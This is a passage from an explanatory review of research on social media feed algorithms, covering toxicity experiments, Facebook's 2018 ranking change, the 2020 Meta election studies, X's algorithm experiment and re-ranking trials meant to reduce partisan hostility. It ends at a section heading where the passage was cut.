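Many studies have found that hostile posts get more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people shared Facebook and Twitter posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. These findings are correlations from the United States in the years before the 2020 election, so they can't establish whether hostility caused the sharing, and the pattern may not hold in other countries.

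Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an experiment to test the effects of toxic content. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, it began to hide toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that roughly three in ten people would object. Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

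People in this group used the platforms less:

- Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%.
- Advertisements seen fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.
- An index of nine kinds of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD, which is small.
- Time on 38 other websites rose by 1.8 minutes a day, or 22%, mostly on other social media such as Reddit.

The last result suggests that a platform that hides toxic posts may lose some of its users' time to rivals that don't.

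The experiment had no comparison group in which the extension hid the same number of harmless posts, so part of the decline may come from people having less to read. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people makes it less likely that this explains the whole decline. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though swearing had no such effect. People can therefore open a hateful thread and still wish it hadn't appeared.

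Some engagement with hostile posts may also reflect a wish to know what one's friends and allies are arguing about, which is harder to dismiss as mere impulse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 users, in which hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Users who had toxic posts hidden also felt lonelier, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side.

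Personalization also affects users differently. In the Indian experiment, showing people random posts reduced the number of toxic posts they shared by 20%, and by 34% among those most interested in such posts. But among users who had previously seen the least toxic content, those shown random posts saw about 13 toxic posts, compared with ten for similar users on the personalized feed. Personalization had reduced these users' exposure to material that it showed to others.

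### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected time on the platform to fall. Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

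Facebook measured the change with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how closely the people were connected. The change worked in business terms. Time spent fell, as predicted, but the drop in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

The effect on users is less clear. In surveys that summer, many people said the quality of their feeds had declined. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal 2018 test in which 0.5% more people reported the highest satisfaction under the new ranking. They also cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being.

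Facebook staff saw the most harm in politics and news. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were succeeding while BuzzFeed's news videos and self-care articles struggled. His example, a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

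They focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal memo he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

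Facebook made other corrections in stages. It reduced the weight of the angry emoji from five to zero by October 2020. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified rankings for civic and health content.

In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook said that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", since partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before the company existed. It added that engaging with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of selecting quotations to make difficult trade-offs look simple, and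 argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than the problems they solve.

Clegg's point about trade-offs is fair, and leaked memos are a partial record. But the defence about the source of division addresses a much broader charge than the one in the memos. Facebook's researchers worried that the formula rewarded attacks, which could be true even if American polarization had older causes.

### How creators adapt

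Politicians and publishers can see which of their posts succeed and write more like them. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

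An independent analysis of Polish data supports only part of this account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts became more likely to receive many shares after 2018, according to Stars and Stripes. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections. Its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, while much of the fighting took place elsewhere. The data suggest that the rewards for negative posts changed, but don't confirm that the main parties changed their tone in response.

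The evidence from the United States has a similar gap. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that total shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. Reuning acknowledged that no one could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the findings "implausible", according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

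Adaptation by creators is hard to measure because most experiments change the feeds of a small group of viewers, while creators still write for everyone else. Suppose hostile posts fill 30% of an ordinary feed and 20% of an experimental one, so the experiment records a fall of 10 points. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, parties might find that attacks no longer helped them and write fewer, and the share might drop to 12%. The experiment would have missed the extra 8 points. It would also miss any harm from adaptation, for example if creators found a way to exploit the new formula.

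The same problem affects the Twitter audit. If years of engagement ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological timeline contained those tweets too, and the comparison understates the ranking's total effect. Ranking also influences which accounts people follow. It can also change what people write by changing what they see. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, though no one had changed what the platforms rewarded.

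### Quality scores and surveys

People who have worked at large platforms often deny that companies optimize for engagement alone. A group of them argued in Lawfare that companies have to care about a platform's health if they want it to last. The workshop participants gave the example of quality scores, which most large platforms also use to rank posts. These scores estimate whether a post is, say, informative, clickbait or spam, regardless of who is viewing it.

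These scores can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. Facebook removed some of them, mainly those that lowered the rank of clickbait and pages overloaded with ads, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months.

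These results suggest that the loss of time and advertising in the six-week toxic-content experiment might also have reversed after several months. Nobody knows whether it would have, because toxic posts may not wear users out the way clickbait does. Longer tests of redesigned feeds have had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues found that use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

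Quality scores also complicate comparisons with chronological feeds. In 2020, moving users to a chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Removing the ranking can therefore make a feed worse, but this doesn't show that engagement predictions favour trustworthy sources, because the ranking also included quality scores.

Surveys address the gap between behaviour and stated preference more directly. A platform asks a small random sample of users about particular posts, trains a model to predict the answers everyone else would give, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive". One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Even so,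 in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The largest recent example is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate how well a video matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. When Facebook's older rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%.

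Meta's result is good evidence that a platform can listen to users without losing their attention. It is much weaker evidence about democratic values, because the question was about personal interest. Users can honestly give five out of five to videos mocking the other party if they enjoy them, and one out of five to news in a regional minority language they don't speak.

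## Do feed algorithms change what citizens think?

Engagement ranking can fill a feed with hostile political posts without changing anyone's politics, because readers may ignore the posts or already agree with them. The most direct test is to switch a platform's own algorithm on or off for randomly chosen users and survey them weeks later. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found almost no effect on attitudes. A smaller one on X in 2023 found an effect, but only among users whose algorithm was switched on.

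### The 2020 election experiments

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Three of them changed how feeds chose posts, and all three ran from 24 September to 23 December:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed. The study covered more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.
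- Another paper led by Guess removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. It drew on 193,880 people who had agreed to take part, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.
- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, lowered the rank of everything posted by friends, pages and groups on a user's own political side. This study had 23,377 participants.

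All three changed what people saw. The table gives the average share of participants' Facebook feeds that came from each political side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

| Feed | From the user's own side | From the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Own side demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

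The chronological feed cut the uncivil posts users saw on Facebook by almost half, although it showed a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares reduced the amount of political news users saw.

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarization or on how far apart people were on political issues. The chronological feed didn't change turnout or knowledge of the campaign either. Participants who saw no reshares knew less about the news, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users.

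These null results are informative because the studies were large. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 SD, and seven of their eight main estimates were no larger than 0.03 SD. They also made 272 comparisons between subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, and found no significant differences.

One likely reason is that political posts are a small part of Facebook, making up 6.9% of the median user's feed. In the like-minded experiment, the treated group saw 92 posts a day from their own side instead of 143. If the 51 removed posts were as political as the median feed, only three or four of them were about politics. The actual number was probably somewhat higher, because participants saw more like-minded political content than most users.

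Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short. They also noted that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and suggested that adding more of it might increase polarization more than removing it decreases polarization. They also could not measure the effects of people's earlier years on Facebook.

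Meta helped shape the questions and methods, but it couldn't block publication, and the academics took no money from the company. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

### Meta's emergency changes

The main criticism of the chronological-feed study concerns the ranked feed it used for comparison. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, known as "break-glass" measures. They aimed to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily, according to Tech Policy Press. The study didn't report these changes, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

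Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would normally be only about 22% lower. That is an extreme case, since only a little over half of the experiment came after election day. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently, and no one outside Meta knows when most of the measures began.

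Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the ranking changed during the experiment.

The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally shields people from untrustworthy news. It weakens the findings on attitudes less, but it still matters there. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, they also reduced the difference between the feeds being compared, which might have changed people's attitudes had it been larger. The like-minded experiment is less affected, since both of its groups had ranked feeds and the measures presumably applied to both.

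### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The participants in Meta's experiments had already been using ranked feeds, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people start using one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both starting and stopping use of a ranked feed, without X's cooperation. X offered a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a feed and paid them $2.50 to stick to it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. 4,965 people did so.

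Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological feed. The experiment randomly assigned about half of each group to switch feeds, while the rest kept the feed they had. The effect of turning the algorithm on is the difference between those who switched and those who stayed among the original chronological-feed users. The effect of turning it off is the same comparison among the original ranked-feed users. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

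| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on, and hardly moved (0.02 SD) when they switched it off.

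The first row measures which issues people consider most important. A person can rank inflation, immigration or crime highest and still disagree with Republicans about what to do. About 20% of people who stayed on the chronological feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched. The pattern of answers suggests that the change was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters.

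Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification. Roland Hodler suggests in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change. Time can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarization within days by re-ranking posts on X, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A study that measured only how warmly people felt about the two parties would have missed the shift in opinion.

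### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The ranked feed had more conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6% in the chronological feed) and slightly more liberal ones (33.0% against 32.0%). It also had more posts by political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer by news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%). Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

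People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which they weren't using. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

Switching off X's feed algorithm doesn't undo the follows that resulted from its recommendations. Suppose a user follows three activists whose posts she first saw in "For you". If she later goes back to "Following", X stops showing her posts from accounts she doesn't follow, but she still sees the activists' posts.

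This would explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in 2020. Facebook and Instagram users had already had years to follow accounts while using a ranked feed. Most of the X sample had also been using a ranked feed, and their attitudes didn't change either when they switched to a chronological one.

The final survey fits this account. The average score for prioritizing Republican issues was 38% among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 43% among those who switched from it to the ranked feed, and 43% to 44% among long-standing users of the ranked feed, whichever feed they had been assigned. For views of Zelensky, the corresponding figures were 33%, 41%, and 40% to 41%. Seven weeks on the ranked feed seem to have brought newcomers' views close to those of long-standing users. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the similarity may have other causes.

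The explanation works less well for the experiment on like-minded posts. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups that people were already connected to, the kind of exposure a chronological feed leaves in place, but attitudes still didn't change. Cutting exposure by one-third may have been too little, especially as participants reacted more often to the like-minded posts they did see.

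The studies also measured different things. Nyhan and colleagues scored many answers by how well they matched the person's own political side. A general shift to the right would raise that score for conservatives and lower it for liberals, so the average might not move. This probably isn't the full explanation, since they found no significant difference when they compared liberals and conservatives.

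Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments where people leave a platform, which cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In Meta's 2020 experiment, a random subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the preset significance threshold, so it is weak support at best.

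### How reliable is the X result?

The main findings come from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, split into groups of 626 and 580, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points for Republican priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. The combined index is stronger evidence than any single question because it avoids the risk of selecting a few chance results from many.

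An effect of 0.12 SD is also large for this field. In the published peer reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026), one referee noted that algorithms' effects on attitudes in field experiments are usually much smaller than 0.10 SD. As an example of a relatively large effect, the referee cited 0.03 to 0.06 SD for affective polarization in a study of 17,635 people. Small studies that find statistically significant effects tend to overestimate them, and the interval for the X index (0.04 to 0.21 SD) includes effects much smaller than 0.12 SD.

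In this sample, people who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than other participants, used X more often and relied on it more for hard news. This doesn't undermine the finding that the algorithm changed their opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned feeds within the group. But it complicates the asymmetry, which is a difference between two self-selected groups. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, but they couldn't rule out differences in unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. An experiment with people new to a platform would be a better test.

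Participants also knew which feed they were using, unlike those in the like-minded experiment, and they reported their own opinions. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded a similar rate, 89%, among the minority who installed it. The data on which accounts participants followed don't depend on self-reports, but they cover only the 2,387 people whose accounts the researchers could examine.

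Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second, a loss of 17.8%. The paper reports attrition of 21.8%, perhaps because it includes people who were assigned a feed but never completed the first survey. Dropout would bias the results if, for example, liberals who disliked the ranked feed were especially likely to leave. Overall dropout was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, and the effects persisted when the researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted them.

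The direction of the shift may be specific to the United States in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Elsewhere, the algorithm might favour another side. Within the sample, the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

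X has also replaced the algorithm since the 2023 experiment. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that a model trained on engagement will still favour populist and right-wing accounts, because their emotional posts draw a disproportionate share of reactions. The experiment can't confirm this prediction because it tested the old algorithm.

### Effects on the debate as a whole

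A feed could also change how a whole public is connected without changing anyone's survey answers. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) studied this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a simulation based on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. Their model first estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, given what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts. It then estimates which of those posts the user retweets.

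Pisani and colleagues measured segregation by how strongly the politicians and outlets clustered into groups with separate audiences. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, segregation fell in every month, and users spread their retweets over more accounts but retweeted modestly less. Simulated warnings about misinformation and reminders to think about accuracy left segregation essentially unchanged. The 2020 experiments could not have detected such a change, because they gave chronological feeds to scattered individuals and measured each person separately.

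The model reproduces real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and observed values. It treats posts by politicians and news outlets as fixed, so it can't show how they would adapt to a new feed. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, which excludes the newly followed accounts that Gauthier and colleagues consider important.

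## Can re-ranking a feed reduce political hostility, and what does it cost?

Re-ranking starts from the feed a platform has already chosen and moves particular posts up or down, whereas a chronological feed discards the platform's ranking altogether. In two field experiments that began in 2024, re-ranked feeds reduced Americans' partisan hostility by about two degrees or less on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. Use fell little on most of the platforms and rose on one, but users in the larger experiment liked the new feeds slightly less.

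### From a survey scale to a ranking score

Platforms record what people click, but nobody has comparable records of which posts made readers despise their opponents, so a platform that wanted to rank by hostility would have little to train a model on. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, get round this by borrowing from survey research. A "societal objective function" is their name for a ranking goal built in three steps:

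1. Choose a scale that social scientists already use to measure the problem in surveys.
2. Rewrite it as a codebook, a set of instructions for people who rate posts by hand, and check that the raters agree with one another.
3. Turn the codebook into instructions for a large language model, check its scores against the human ones, and use them in the ranking.

Their scale covers eight anti-democratic attitudes:

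- partisan animosity, or hostility towards the other party
- approval of undemocratic practices
- approval of violence on behalf of one's party
- willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship (cooperation between the parties)
- social distrust
- social distance, such as not wanting friends from the other party
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The model scores how strongly a post promotes each attitude and adds up the eight scores. A platform could then subtract the total from the post's engagement score:

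S′ = S − λh

S is the engagement score from the earlier formula, h is the hostility score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose Post B, the insult, has a hostility score of 0.9 and Post A, the council summary, has a score of 0. With a penalty weight of 0.4, the insult loses 0.36 and falls from 0.48 to 0.12, below the summary's 0.20. The order flips once the weight exceeds about 0.31, which is the 0.28 gap between the posts' engagement scores divided by the insult's hostility score of 0.9.

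The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the engagement weights. If the platform doubled all of those weights, the insult would score 0.60 after the penalty and the summary 0.40, so the insult would rank above the summary again. Platforms change their weights often, so they would have to keep adjusting the penalty.

Adding up the eight scores could also give similar totals to a post that calls for violence and one that only refuses to compromise. The scale comes from a test of 25 ways to reduce partisan hostility, from which Voelkel (2024) concluded that no unifying construct underlies the psychology of polarization and democracy. Survey researchers designed the scale to measure people's attitudes, not the content of posts, so the model also has to distinguish a journalist quoting a threat from someone making one.

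### Demoting hostile posts

Jia and colleagues first tried the method on a prepared feed of political posts scored by human raters. They divided 1,380 US partisans into seven groups. Three groups saw feeds that used the scores to demote hostile posts, replace them or cover them with warnings. Three others saw an engagement-based, a chronological or an ideologically balanced feed, and the last saw none. Compared with the engagement-based feed, demotion reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 SD and replacement by 0.20 SD. Neither made people engage less, enjoy the feed less or feel that it threatened free speech.

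The language model GPT-4 then scored the same kind of posts, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75. In a second experiment with 558 people, demoting posts based on GPT-4's scores again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are large for this field, but the feeds were entirely political, so they contained far more posts to demote than most people's feeds do.

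Piccardi and colleagues, including Jia, tested the method on people's own X feeds in the summer of 2024 and published the final version in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts X sent to the "For You" page and passed them to the researchers' server. The server scored the posts and sent them back in a new order, with a delay of about three seconds. The extension needs no help from the platform, but it works only in a desktop browser and can't change what the platform sends.

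The researchers used a simpler rule than the formula above, counting a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. A post that endorsed violence but expressed none of the other attitudes would not count. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds qualified. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. In a separate experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics. Both experiments had control groups with unchanged feeds, and 1,256 people finished.

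| | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with the control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Both confidence intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because seeing more hostility and seeing less shifted warmth in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

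The 2020 Facebook experiments changed which people and pages users saw, and had no detectable effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility users saw, regardless of who posted it. They also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. Posts about politics or social issues made up 32% of what their participants saw, a far larger share than most Facebook users saw in 2020.

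Demotion had no statistically significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the differences it found were real. People whose feeds had posts demoted liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If real, those differences would be drops of 16% and 38%, which a platform would certainly notice, so the figures don't quite support Piccardi and colleagues' conclusion that any effect would be small.

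### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied these algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States. Each of the 9,386 participants saw feeds ranked by one of the five algorithms or by the platforms' usual ranking. The posts in every feed passed through the same server with the same delay, so participants couldn't tell from a slower feed that their ranking had been changed.

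**Uprank Bridging** used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the language of comments. It ranked posts and comments by their average score for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The platform's engagement predictions still determined which 50 or so posts were available, but not their order. Posts moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

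**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but subtracted points for bad qualities, such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.

**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict common beliefs about the parties. The instructions to the language model GPT-4o included examples such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans and Texas producing more solar energy than California.

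**Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with other such posts that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval across political divides. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the model's predictions.

**Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets that matched the topics in the user's feed. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It deleted nothing, and the added stories could make up at most 15% of the posts in a user's feed.

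The table compares each algorithm with the usual ranking. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
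| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Only two of the five algorithms, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization on their own. The experiment was too small to show whether they work better than the other three. The estimates for all five point toward a reduction, which is more encouraging. Jigsaw partly funded the tests of the two algorithms that use its tool, and some of its staff are among the paper's authors.

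The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the 10% level. About half the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 in Piccardi's experiment as a sign that the findings replicate. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, and Stray's larger experiment found no significant change on that measure.

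Stray and colleagues found no significant overall effects on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and news knowledge, which they had designed Add News to improve. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Among participants who weren't Democrats, news knowledge fell by 0.15 SD. With so many subgroup comparisons, this could be chance, but it is a drawback that an average across both parties would hide.

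### What users and platforms lose

The changes in daily use were small in absolute terms, but participants spent little time on these platforms to begin with. They averaged about 5.5 active minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only the desktop sites. Relative to those averages, the new rankings cut time on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, and raised it on X by about 11%. A 7% loss would matter a great deal to a company that makes its money from advertising.

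The combined figures for time also seem to come mainly from the two Perspective algorithms. On every platform, the figures are within 0.001 minutes of the supplement's separate estimate for those two, whereas a simple average of all five algorithms would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. This is probably because the Perspective algorithms started in September and the other three in October, while the statistical model gives most of the control group a September start. The gain on X is still good evidence that a platform's own ranking doesn't always hold attention best. It is weaker evidence that prosocial ranking in general would raise use, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute.

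The statistical evidence is stronger for the decline in user experience than for the decline in polarization. The survey asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in user experience. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to one's beliefs are unpleasant to read. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that nobody had really tested the algorithms on users first. If the lack of testing caused the decline, a platform could probably fix some of it.

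An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, had a more encouraging result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 partisan users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological and one ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

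The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also made users see their networks as more hostile to the other party. The redesigned feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

Brady's redesigned feed was built to contain less toxicity, so finding less toxicity in it shows little, as one referee of the original plan pointed out. The effect on users is a harder test. A summary of the paper reports that the feed did not significantly change partisan animosity, although it helped people judge what others consider appropriate to post. Brady's team designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.20 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which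 was about a seventh of that size.

The two experiments also used different comparisons. Brady's team compared its redesigned feed with an engagement algorithm it had built itself. Stray and colleagues compared theirs with the platforms' own rankings, which the companies have tuned for years and which often include quality scores and user surveys. Brady's engagement algorithm should be easier to beat on user satisfaction than the platforms' rankings.

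### Is the effect too small to matter?

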